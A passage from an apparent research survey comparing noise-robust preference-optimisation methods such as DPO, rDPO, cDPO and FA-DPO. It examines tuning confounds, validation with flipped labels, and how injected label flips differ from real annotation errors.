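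So early stopping alone doesn't remove PLC-DPO's advantage on HH at β = 0.01. It's less clear whether a better β or learning rate would. A method that never improves on its starting model may be using unsuitable training settings, and a higher β would have kept it closer to that model during training. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of wrong labels from those of poor responses, since a correctly labelled pair can still train the model to imitate a reply worse than its own.

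### Choosing β and a checkpoint without correct labels

Someone with real preference data can't choose β or a checkpoint with correct validation labels, because they don't have any. Fortunately, random flips in the validation set preserve the ranking by accuracy. If a model has a true accuracy of $A$, its expected accuracy on labels with flip rate ε is

$$A' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,A$$

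With 20% flips, accuracies of 66% and 64% become 59.6% and 58.4%. The better model still scores higher on average, but its lead falls from 2 points to 1.2.

Flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the validation labels shrinks the expected accuracy difference between two models by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, which makes the better model harder to identify. Suppose one model leads by 2 points on correct labels, and the two disagree on 10% of 2,000 validation pairs. The difference has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the worse model would come out ahead by chance about 0.2% of the time. With 20% of the labels flipped, the expected lead falls to 1.2 points, but the standard error stays about the same because flips don't change how often the models disagree. The worse model would then come out ahead about 4.5% of the time. Recovering the original reliability takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$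 times as many pairs, or 2.8 times at 20% flips. The same factor appears in the bound for rDPO.

Validation loss is less safe. Because $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the expected DPO loss on flipped validation labels is

$$L' = L + \varepsilon M$$

where $L$ is the loss on correct labels and $M$ is the average margin on correct labels. The second term counts against models with large margins. Take one model with a loss of 0.60 and an average margin of 0.5, and another with a loss of 0.62 and an average margin of 0.2. At 20% flips their losses become 0.70 and 0.66, so the ranking reverses. Choosing β or a checkpoint this way will tend to favour models that haven't learned strong preferences.

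If the flip rate is known, the rDPO loss corrects the problem. On flipped labels, it equals the ordinary validation loss minus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the average margin, both measured on those labels. In the example, the first model's average margin is 0.3, and subtracting a third of it brings the loss back to 0.60. The rDPO loss is safer for validation than for training, because the model can't lower it by pushing the margins of individual validation pairs to extremes.

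Both calculations hold only if the flips are independent of the responses. This applies to the original errors in the dataset as well as the injected ones. If annotators wrongly favour long answers, for example, a model that learns this mistake from the training labels will score higher on the validation labels.

The larger difficulty is that accuracy may not track output quality even when the validation labels are correct. In Luo and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs with 30% of labels flipped, the one-epoch DPO model is 0.6 points more accurate on clean labels than the two-epoch model, but its win rate is 8 points lower. Choosing PLC-DPO's training length by accuracy at that flip rate would lower its win rate by 21 points. Without flips, choosing by accuracy correctly gives two epochs for both methods.

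Validation loss can also mislead. Luo and colleagues tried different suspicion thresholds for RW-DPO with 20% of labels flipped, and a threshold of 0.5 gave a validation loss of 0.773. The reference model, whose margins are all zero, has a loss of 0.693, so by this measure training made the model worse. Yet the trained model's answers won 69.7% of comparisons with a one-epoch DPO model, only 3 points less than at the threshold with the lowest loss.

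These scores can diverge because preference accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, not on how much training has changed the model's answers. After accuracy stops improving, further training can still make the answers better, until the model changes too much and they get worse.

In other experiments, accuracy is a better guide. Chowdhury and colleagues report a strong correlation between accuracy on correct labels and the mean reward of generated text. On HH with 40% flips, Dr. DPO has both the highest accuracy and the highest win rate of the methods that Wu and colleagues compared. A model that recognizes positive film reviews can probably write them too, because film reviews have one obvious quality to learn, while replies to open-ended requests have many.

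One alternative is to train a separate reward model on the flipped labels and use it to score the answers from each checkpoint. The reward model that Kong and colleagues trained on Golden HH still ranked most test pairs correctly at 40% flips, so it might be good enough to compare checkpoints at that noise level. The reward model should learn from different pairs than the language model does, or both could repeat the same memorized errors. It could also have its own biases, so the final evaluation would need a different judge.

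### Tuning effect or noise resistance

The best evidence for a tuning effect comes from Golden HH, whose labels are almost free of noise. When Cho and colleagues trained on it without flipping any labels, PLC-DPO should have had almost nothing to correct. Yet its average win rate against DPO was 72.7% with Qwen2.5-7B, 73.1% with Llama-3-8B and 80.4% with Mistral-7B. These leads are larger than those on UltraFeedback, whose labels are much noisier.

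The results for individual prompt sets suggest that the DPO runs went wrong. With Mistral-7B on HH prompts, PLC-DPO won 99.4% of comparisons against DPO, and the method that Cho and colleagues label rDPO won 98.9%. The other four robust methods won between 48.8% and 52.0%. A properly trained DPO model shouldn't lose 99% of the time to a model trained on the same consistent labels. DPO and those four methods probably failed in a similar way, which a higher β, a lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint might have prevented.

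The rDPO row may show results for a method that controls answer length, not for robust DPO. If so, its success would suggest that DPO's answers on Golden HH had become far too long or too short. That problem would come from the training recipe or from how DPO handles length, not from wrong labels.

Dr. DPO also has a large lead without injected flips on TL;DR, the summarization dataset. Wu and colleagues used β = 0.5 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for both methods and varied only the sampling temperature used to write the summaries:

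| Sampling temperature | DPO win rate | Dr. DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.06 | 62.36 |
| 0.25 | 46.74 | 67.34 |
| 0.5 | 46.70 | 71.29 |
| 0.75 | 39.50 | 63.91 |
| 1 | 21.28 | 27.75 |

Choosing the best sampling temperature for each method leaves a gap of 24.6 points, so less random outputs don't fully explain Dr. DPO's advantage. The remaining gap may arise because TL;DR contains many wrong labels, or because the shared β and learning rate suit Dr. DPO better than DPO. Liang and colleagues' ROPO had a similar lead on this dataset before any labels were flipped. Neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations without a tuned DPO baseline.

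Luo and colleagues describe a related problem in simulations. They used a very weak penalty on large parameters because a stronger one shrinks every estimate, including the one from correct labels. With a stronger penalty, a method that inflates its estimates can beat the fit to correct labels without identifying any label errors. A short training run similarly limits how far a language model moves from its starting point. This could be why PLC-DPO and RW-DPO beat DPO trained on clean labels in the UltraFeedback test.

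Several results, however, are hard to explain by tuning alone. Dr. DPO's lead in win rate on HH is much larger with 40% of labels flipped than with none, while its divergence from the reference model stays close to DPO's. If Dr. DPO were only moving faster, it should have ended up further from the reference model. The win rates in that study vary enough that it is uncertain exactly how much the lead grows, but the lead in accuracy also grows a little.

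PLC-DPO's lead also depends on flips in some datasets. On Nectar, it did no better than DPO when the labels had no flips, but it clearly won when both trained on labels with 30% flips. The shared recipe was evidently adequate for DPO on clean labels. This suggests that the lead comes from noise resistance but doesn't prove it, because flips can also change which recipe is best. For instance, if flips slow DPO down, more training might restore part of its performance, and under a fixed recipe the slowdown would look like a lack of robustness.

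In the simulations, the robust loss RW-DPO improved the direction of the learned preferences when flips fell only on obvious comparisons. Changing β couldn't do this, because it only rescales DPO's estimate. But RW-DPO didn't improve the direction under random flips, which are the kind used in the language-model tests.

The evidence is strongest for Dr. DPO on HH, where the gain persists across values of β and doesn't require moving further from the reference model. It is weakest for the claim that PLC-DPO and RW-DPO outperform DPO trained on clean labels, because nobody tuned that DPO baseline.

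### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would tune each method with the same number of training runs. For DPO, 12 runs could cover four values of β and three learning rates. For Dr. DPO, the same 12 runs would also have to cover β′. Methods that assume a flip rate would need either an estimate of it or some of their runs to tune it. Each run would save perhaps ten checkpoints, since evaluating a checkpoint takes much less compute than training another model.

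The same gold reward model should label the training data and score the final answers, so that the flips are the only label errors by the scoring standard. The experimenters would use flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40% and choose settings using either flipped validation labels or a reward model trained on those labels. They would then retrain with each chosen setting on five new seeds and score the results on prompts not used in the search.

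For every checkpoint, they would plot the average gold reward against the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. They can estimate this divergence by sampling answers from the trained model at a sampling temperature of 1 and averaging the log-ratio $s(y)$. Such a plot separates a method that gets more reward from the same amount of movement from one that simply moves faster. The possible results would have different meanings:

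| Result after tuning | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Same curve at every flip rate | The robust method mainly changes training speed |
| Robust curve equally far above DPO's with and without flips | The method trains better, but not because it resists flips |
| Same curve without flips, robust curve higher with flips | The method resists flips |
| Robust curve higher only against DPO at its default settings | The published gain came from tuning |

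Such an experiment is practical for small models. Luo and colleagues report that a two-epoch RW-DPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B takes about 3.2 hours on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Comparing five methods at three flip rates would take 180 runs for the search and 75 for the final seeds. At 3.2 hours each, that is 816 hours, or a little over four days on eight cards. Generating and scoring the answers would take additional time.

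None of the four studies in the first table ran the full test. Wu and colleagues came closest with their film-review sweeps, which use a known reward, vary β for both DPO and Dr. DPO, and include 40% flips, but they didn't search over learning rates and checkpoints. The UltraFeedback benchmark would be the most useful place to start, because its DPO runs were still improving when training stopped. Even a few DPO runs with a higher learning rate or a third epoch would show whether PLC-DPO and RW-DPO lead mostly because they improve faster.

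## How injected flips compare with real label errors

Injected flips differ from real label errors in number and in which pairs they affect. The noise level of 20% to 40% that papers often cite comes from figures that measure disagreement, which occurs even when nobody makes a mistake. In the one direct comparison, moving the flips to close pairs barely changed the methods' ranking but reduced their gains over DPO. When errors depend on a feature such as length, the ranking of cDPO and rDPO can reverse. On most datasets without injected flips, neither reliably beats DPO.

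### Where the 20% to 40% comes from

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *PORT* that 20% to 40% of the annotations in commonly used preference datasets contain labelling errors, citing the ROPO paper. Liang and colleagues make a weaker claim in that paper. They cite seven earlier works for "preference noise" at those levels in various scenarios, and they count both incorrect and ambiguous preferences as noise.

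Measurements of this size usually compare one source of preferences with another. In AlpacaFarm, a single human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time. A Skywork reward model's preferences differ from 22.9% of UltraFeedback's labels. The estimate for HH is a rate of inconsistent feedback, which is above 25%. None of these figures comes from checking labels against a known correct answer.

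Two annotators can disagree without either making a mistake. If each prefers the first response with probability $p$, they disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. Under Bradley–Terry, that is 21% for a pair with a true margin of 2 and 39% for a margin of 1. We would therefore expect 20% to 40% disagreement on pairs with margins between about 1 and 2, even with no flipped labels. DPO already allows for this kind of disagreement.

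Even if every disagreement came from a mistake, the error rate would be lower than the disagreement rate, because either annotator could be wrong. Two annotators who each err independently at rate $e$ disagree on $2e(1-e)$ of the pairs. A disagreement rate of 20% corresponds to an error rate of 11%, and 40% to 28%. AlpacaFarm compares one label with a majority of three, and its disagreement rate would correspond to an error rate of about 27%.

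Disagreement between annotators can also understate how many labels are wrong. Annotators who all favour long answers will agree on the wrong label when the longer answer is worse.

The flip rate is easier to estimate from pairs with an obvious winner, because real differences in judgment are rare there. With 20% random flips, two labels for an obvious pair would still differ 32% of the time. On Golden HH, where the winner is usually obvious, the best models' accuracy implies a flip rate of at most about 2%. HH and UltraFeedback contain too many close pairs to bound the flip rate this way.

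Liang and colleagues and *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) both cite, without its context, a finding that 10% more noise can lower DPO's performance by 30%. The finding comes from the gold-reward experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler, where losses of that size occurred only above 40% noise.

### Injected flips add to existing errors

Suppose a share $e$ of a dataset's labels is already wrong and an experimenter flips each label with probability ε. The total share of wrong labels becomes

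$$e + \varepsilon - 2e\varepsilon$$

The last term appears because flipping a wrong label corrects it. If 25% of the labels are wrong and the experimenter flips 20% at random, the flips correct about 5% of all labels and make another 15% wrong, which leaves about 35% wrong.

The next table starts from 25% wrong labels, roughly the estimate for HH. The last column uses the factor $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ from the theory section, with $\varepsilon$ set to the total error rate. This assumes that the existing errors are as random as the injected ones.

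| Injected flips | Total wrong labels | Value of 100 pairs, in correctly labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 25 |
| 10% | 30% | 16 |
| 20% | 35% | 9 |
| 30% | 40% | 4 |
| 40% | 45% | 1 |

A result reported at 20% flips would then come from training with 35% label errors, and one reported at 40% would come from training on nearly random labels. The first row is the one that matters to someone training on HH. Published comparisons usually give it the least attention because all the methods tend to score close together there.

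If a quarter of a dataset's original labels are wrong, DPO has lost much of the available information before any labels are flipped. The drop in performance from 0% to 20% injected flips measures only the additional loss, so a small drop doesn't show that the dataset's own errors are harmless.

If the real error rate is closer to 10%, the total error rate is 26% after flipping 20% of labels and 42% after flipping 40%. Two datasets with the same injected flip rate can therefore have quite different total error rates, and studies rarely try to estimate the difference.

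### Flips on close pairs

Real annotators presumably make more mistakes when two responses are similar in quality. Zhu and colleagues provide a little evidence from 128 HH pairs. They split the pairs into halves by how much more probability the starting model assigned to the words of the chosen response than to those of the rejected one. A reward model's ranking matched the label for 83% of pairs in the half with the wider gap and 59% in the other half. Random errors could produce part of that difference, because the gap is calculated from the labels.

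The same study has the most direct comparison of uniform flips with flips on close pairs. For its second kind of noise, it labels the better response as the winner with probability $\sigma(\alpha d)$, where $d$ is the true margin and a smaller $\alpha$ means a less reliable annotator. Errors then fall mostly on pairs with a small $d$.

Close-pair errors are much easier for DPO to handle than uniform flips, because the labels still follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with every true margin multiplied by α. If α is one half, margins of 4 and 2 become 2 and 1, and halving β restores the log-ratio differences that DPO would have learned from a reliable annotator. Uniform flips shrink large margins more than small ones, so no single β can undo them. A noise correction that assumes uniform flips is therefore wrong for close-pair errors, at least with unlimited data.

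Zhu and colleagues used ten methods to train models on the harmlessness part of HH, with a noise level of 40% and β = 0.1. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the starting model's on 100 safety prompts. The results exclude ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. The table covers six of the methods.

| Method | Win rate, uniform flips | Win rate, close-pair flips | Lead over DPO, uniform | Lead over DPO, close-pair |
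|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.4 | 53.5 | – | – |
| IPO | 54.2 | 52.6 | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| cDPO | 57.6 | 54.8 | +4.2 | +1.3 |
| rDPO | 58.4 | 55.3 | +5.0 | +1.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 61.8 | 58.5 | +8.4 | +5.0 |
| PORT | 65.9 | 62.5 | +12.5 | +9.0 |

Only DPO and IPO swap ranks among the ten methods. DPO does equally well with both kinds of noise, which fits Gao, Alon and Metzler's finding that the type of noise made no significant difference to DPO at equal noise rates. The robust methods' lead shrinks by about 3 points with real errors. This would be expected if they work by detecting labels that strongly contradict the model, because a wrong label on a close pair contradicts it only weakly.

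With at most 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the ranking of methods with similar win rates is uncertain under either kind of noise. The study also reports the share of answers that a safety classifier rated safe, but this measure adds little independent evidence. Methods with the same safety rate have almost the same win rate, probably because GPT-4 also mostly judged safety on these prompts.

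PORT's own lead may have another cause. The method weights each token position separately, giving less weight where the rejected response's token is unusually probable relative to the chosen response's token. With the constants Zhu and colleagues chose, the weights range from 1.1 to 2.0, while DPO's weight is always 1. PORT therefore trained with an effective β between 0.11 and 0.20, compared with 0.1 for DPO. Zhu and colleagues also selected the constants on a validation set with correct labels, using a score that tended to rise with the weights.

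Their theory supports a narrow use of such methods. They show that, under close-pair noise, down-weighting reduces gradient error when α is below 1, meaning the labels are less reliable than the true margins imply. It brings no benefit at α = 1, where annotators disagree only as much as Bradley–Terry predicts. Much of the "noise" in the 20% to 40% range could be this predicted disagreement.

### Flips that follow a feature

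Errors that depend on an irrelevant feature are more dangerous than random flips, because they all push the model in the same direction. If annotators pick long answers out of laziness, training on more of their labels will make the model write long answers.

Xu and colleagues designed flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) for such errors. It uses the exact likelihood loss from the theory section, but with a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair:

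$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

A small logistic model predicts $\varepsilon_x$ from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model and their DPO log-ratios. Training begins with a warm-up and then alternates between the two models. If $\varepsilon_x$ is one half, the pair has no influence, and above one half FA-DPO reverses the label. For the earlier pair with a margin of 2, an estimate of 0.2 gives a push of 0.09 with the correct label and 0.23 with the flipped one. The corresponding pushes under DPO are 0.12 and 0.88.

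The language model is guaranteed to learn the right preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and the flip model is guaranteed to converge quickly if the preferences are correct. Neither guarantee covers the start of training, when both the probabilities and the preferences are wrong. In practice, with 20% of labels flipped on Golden HH, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

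Xu and colleagues created the errors with a logistic model on the same kinds of features, flipping the label of every pair to which the model gave a probability above 0.8. They adjusted the model to flip 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the pairs. A pair's features therefore fully determined whether its label was flipped. This table gives results for Pythia-1B. Win rates are against the model before preference training, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, and accuracy is measured on unflipped test labels.

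| Method | UltraFeedback win rate, 20% flips | UltraFeedback win rate, 40% | UltraFeedback accuracy, 40% | Golden HH win rate, 20% | Golden HH win rate, 40% | Golden HH accuracy, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.35 | 64.35 | 51.87 | 29.95 | 26.85 | 58.63 |
| cDPO | 66.05 | 67.05 | 53.93 | 62.30 | 49.05 | 60.87 |
| rDPO | 54.85 | 57.80 | 47.67 | 53.55 | 54.10 | 56.80 |
| ROPO | 65.55 | 67.25 | 54.07 | 54.30 | 49.20 | 62.00 |
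| FA-DPO | 66.90 | 69.80 | 70.77 | 82.85 | 78.60 | 98.83 |

FA-DPO's accuracy barely falls as the flip rate rises, but its win rate on UltraFeedback is only slightly higher than those of cDPO and ROPO. DPO wins more often there with 40% flips than with 20%. The methods differ more clearly on the larger models. At 40% flips, Llama-3.1-8B won 68.5% of comparisons when trained with FA-DPO and 56.1% with the best of the other methods. At 20% flips, the lead was only 0.6 points.

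On Golden HH, the other methods (DPO, cDPO, rDPO and ROPO) seem to have learned the errors as if they were preferences. Their accuracies are all within about 3 points of 60%. A model that had learned the flipping rule perfectly would score 60%, because it would prefer the right response on the 60% of pairs that the rule doesn't flip and the wrong one on the rest.

DPO's accuracy alone can't prove this, because uniform flips lowered it nearly as much in the Golden HH experiment by Kong and colleagues. The two experiments differ in how well the corrections work. The table shows the corrections' leads over DPO in each experiment, in points of accuracy.

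| Flip rate on Golden HH | cDPO, uniform flips | cDPO, feature-based flips | rDPO, uniform flips | rDPO, feature-based flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +4.0 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +3.2 |
| 20% | +7.1 | −1.0 | +10.2 | +4.3 |
| 40% | +11.7 | +2.2 | +29.6 | −1.8 |

The uniform results come from a different model (phi-2) and a smaller training set, so some of the difference may not be due to the flips. But rDPO's derivation implies the collapse of its lead at 40%. rDPO is unbiased if every pair has the same chance of being flipped. Here the chance was 0% for some pairs and 100% for others, and on the flipped pairs rDPO pushes the model towards the wrong answer harder than DPO does.

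The test of FA-DPO also favoured the method. Xu and colleagues limited its flip model to length features, to imitate a practitioner who doesn't know the true cause of the errors. Its predictions still had a correlation of 0.935 with the real flip probabilities, so length must have explained most of the artificial errors. The flips also came from a logistic model, the same form FA-DPO uses to predict them. The experiment shows that FA-DPO can find an error pattern that roughly fits its model, but doesn't test how well it would handle a pattern its features miss.

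*One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad et al., 2025) treats errors as a second set of preferences mixed in with the true ones. A share ε of the labels comes from a biased annotator who, for example, always prefers the longer answer. Uniform flips are the special case in which that annotator always reverses the true preference. The same ε can therefore produce different error rates. If the longer answer is better half the time, 30% length-biased labels make only 15% of all labels wrong, whereas 30% uniform flips make 30% wrong.

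The CNRPO method needs an extra dataset for each suspected bias. It first teaches the model to show the bias when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. During the main training, it reduces the influence of pairs whose label the model would predict when given the trigger, since the bias may explain that label.

Afzali and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback with 30% length-biased labels and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the starting model on 150 prompts:

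| Method | Win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2 | 407 |
| IPO | 45.2 | 372 |
| cDPO | 33.5 | 366 |
| rDPO | 57.0 | 450 |
| CNRPO | 48.9 | 363 |

rDPO has the highest win rate and the longest answers. It may have learned more of the true preferences, or it may have learned the length bias best and benefited from a judge that shares it. Since rDPO pushes harder on every label, it would amplify both. With the win rate alone, rDPO looks like the most robust method here, although it resisted the injected bias least.

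In a second experiment, Afzali and colleagues measured harmfulness, which a judge's preference for longer answers affects less. They flipped labels on pairs where the rejected response was much more harmful than the chosen one, then used a reward model to score how harmful the trained models' answers were. With 5% flips, rDPO's answers were slightly less harmful than DPO's (3.38 against 3.51). With 15% flips, rDPO's were more harmful (3.96 against 3.67), while cDPO scored 3.28 and CNRPO 2.94.

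### Whether the ranking changes

The table collects the leads of cDPO and rDPO over DPO in win rate under different kinds of error.

| Study | Data | Kind of error | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 30% uniform | −4.6 | +5.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | HH | 40% uniform | +4.2 | +5.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | HH | 40% on close pairs | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 30% by features | +1.9 | −6.9 |
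| Xu and colleagues | Golden HH | 30% by features | +16.7 | +37.1 |
| Afzali and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 30% length-biased | −2.6 | +20.8 |

On UltraFeedback with uniform flips, rDPO does better than DPO and cDPO does worse. With the flips that Xu and colleagues generated from features, the order is reversed, and rDPO stays below DPO at every flip rate they tried. With length-biased labels, rDPO is far ahead again, though perhaps only because of the judge. Results with uniform flips therefore don't establish whether rDPO or cDPO is safer on data with systematic errors.

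Only Zhu and colleagues changed the kind of error and kept everything else the same. The other studies also differ in model, judge and training recipe, and these differences can change how the methods rank even when the noise is the same. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Afzali and colleagues ran uniform flips as a control, which would have taken little extra work.

The methods that perform better under feature-based errors use information that the others lack. CNRPO uses examples of the bias, and FA-DPO uses features chosen because they might predict mistakes. The simulations by Luo and colleagues are consistent with this, since losses without such information hardly improved the direction of the learned preferences when flips followed a misleading feature.

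### Results without injected flips

A method that corrects real label errors should help even on a dataset without injected flips. The next table shows how far each method's win rate is above or below DPO's in that setting. The opponents and judges differ between rows, so the direction of each difference matters more than its size.

| Study | Data and model | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
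| Wu and colleagues | HH, Pythia-2.8B | −2.9 | −2.2 | – | +2.3 |
| Liang and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Llama-2-7B | −6.5 | −2.7 | +8.4 | – |
| Liang and colleagues | TL;DR, Llama-2-7B | −4.6 | −2.0 | +22.0 | – |
| Xu and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.2 | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Golden HH, Pythia-1B | +1.4 | −9.7 | −16.5 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-3-8B | −9.7 | +12.9 | – | +13.3 |

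cDPO rarely helps. Liang and colleagues found it below DPO in five of their six combinations of model and data without injected flips. In a separate TL;DR experiment with GPT-J-6B, an older open model, it also lost to DPO at 10%, 20% and 30% flips and came out ahead only at 40%.

rDPO does worse than DPO in five of the six rows. It beat DPO on HH's original labels in the paper by Chowdhury and colleagues and lost to it on the same dataset in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. If these datasets really had 20% to 40% random flips, rDPO should help on most of them when given a suitable rate. The simplest explanation is that they have fewer flips than that, or that their errors aren't random, so the correction adds variance and removes little bias.

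Without injected flips, FA-DPO has higher accuracy than DPO on UltraFeedback (73.1% against 68.2%) but not a higher win rate (66.9% against 67.0%). On Golden HH, which has almost no label errors to correct, FA-DPO scores 88.7% and DPO scores 87.0%. FA-DPO's large leads in win rate appear only after Xu and colleagues add errors of the kind it can model.

ROPO has the largest gains, which are on TL;DR, and human judgments give them some support. In the GPT-J-6B experiment, people preferred its summaries to DPO's on 71% of 100 prompts without injected flips, and on about 80% when 20% or 40% of labels were flipped. Its lead on the original data could still come from an untuned DPO baseline rather than label errors in TL;DR. ROPO can also do much worse than DPO, as it did on Golden HH.

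Liang and colleagues also tested a realistic source of label errors. They generated 80,000 extra pairs of summaries with GPT-J-6B and used Qwen-Max, a language model from Alibaba, to label them without any human check. Adding these pairs to TL;DR raised ROPO's win rate from 82.3% to 86.6% and DPO's from 73.2% to 78.4%. DPO thus gained at least as much as ROPO from labels that were supposed to be noisy. However, Qwen-Max also judged the results, so most of the new labels were correct by the judge's standard.

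The largest set of such results comes from Cho and colleagues, who report 57 comparisons without injected flips for PLC-DPO and competing methods. The win rates of two competing methods depend heavily on the training data. What they label rDPO, which may be a method for controlling answer length, averages a 45.4% win rate on UltraFeedback and 78.9% on Golden HH, while ROPO averages 59.6% and 39.0%. Golden HH has so few label errors that neither score on it can measure how well a method corrects them.

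The RE-PO paper (ICLR 2026) reports gains on AlpacaEval 2 without injected flips, but RE-PO never reached 50% in the uniform-flip test by Cho and colleagues. A practitioner who chose methods by that test would not have chosen RE-PO.

### What a random-flip result predicts

A random-flip test is most predictive when the real errors have nothing to do with content, as when a script swaps two columns for part of a dataset or a tired annotator clicks without reading. For such errors, the main question is the flip rate. Low rates deserve more attention than they get, because most datasets are unlikely to have 40% accidental flips. In the two-epoch UltraFeedback test by Luo and colleagues, a correction that undid all of the damage from 10% flips would gain only about 4 points.

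For errors on close pairs, the comparison by Zhu and colleagues suggests that methods rank the same way as they do under injected flips, but with gains of a different size. This evidence is weak because it comes from one experiment with 100 prompts. The theory also suggests a simpler remedy, since tuning β in DPO itself can undo this kind of noise.

The test predicts little about how a method will handle biases that annotators share. Uniform flips weaken every preference but never train the model on a consistently false one, so a method can pass even if it can't recognize a misleading pattern. A lead at a high flip rate also doesn't predict a lead on the original dataset, as rDPO's results showed in tests by Liang and colleagues.

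Injection is the only design in which the experimenters know exactly which labels are wrong, and this is the best argument for it. They can count how many flips a method finds, see how performance changes with the flip rate, and attribute the change to the flips because nothing else differs. With real errors, a person or a model has to judge which labels are wrong, and that judgement can be wrong too. For example, many of the UltraFeedback labels that conflict with the Skywork model's output may be correct.

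This is a good argument for injecting errors, but it doesn't favour uniform ones. Zhu and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and Afzali and colleagues all knew which labels they had altered or biased. A study can inject uniform flips, close-pair flips and length-dependent flips at the same total rate with the same code, and report the result without flips beside them. (Deliberate attacks are a separate threat, because an attacker can choose the pairs that do the most damage.)

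To compare injected flips with real label errors, several careful annotators could relabel a few thousand pairs from HH or UltraFeedback. Experimenters could then estimate how often the original label contradicts a clear majority of the annotators, and whether those cases are close pairs, long answers or neither. They could inject errors with the same pattern and use the relabelled pairs to check whether a method that finds the injected errors also finds the original ones.
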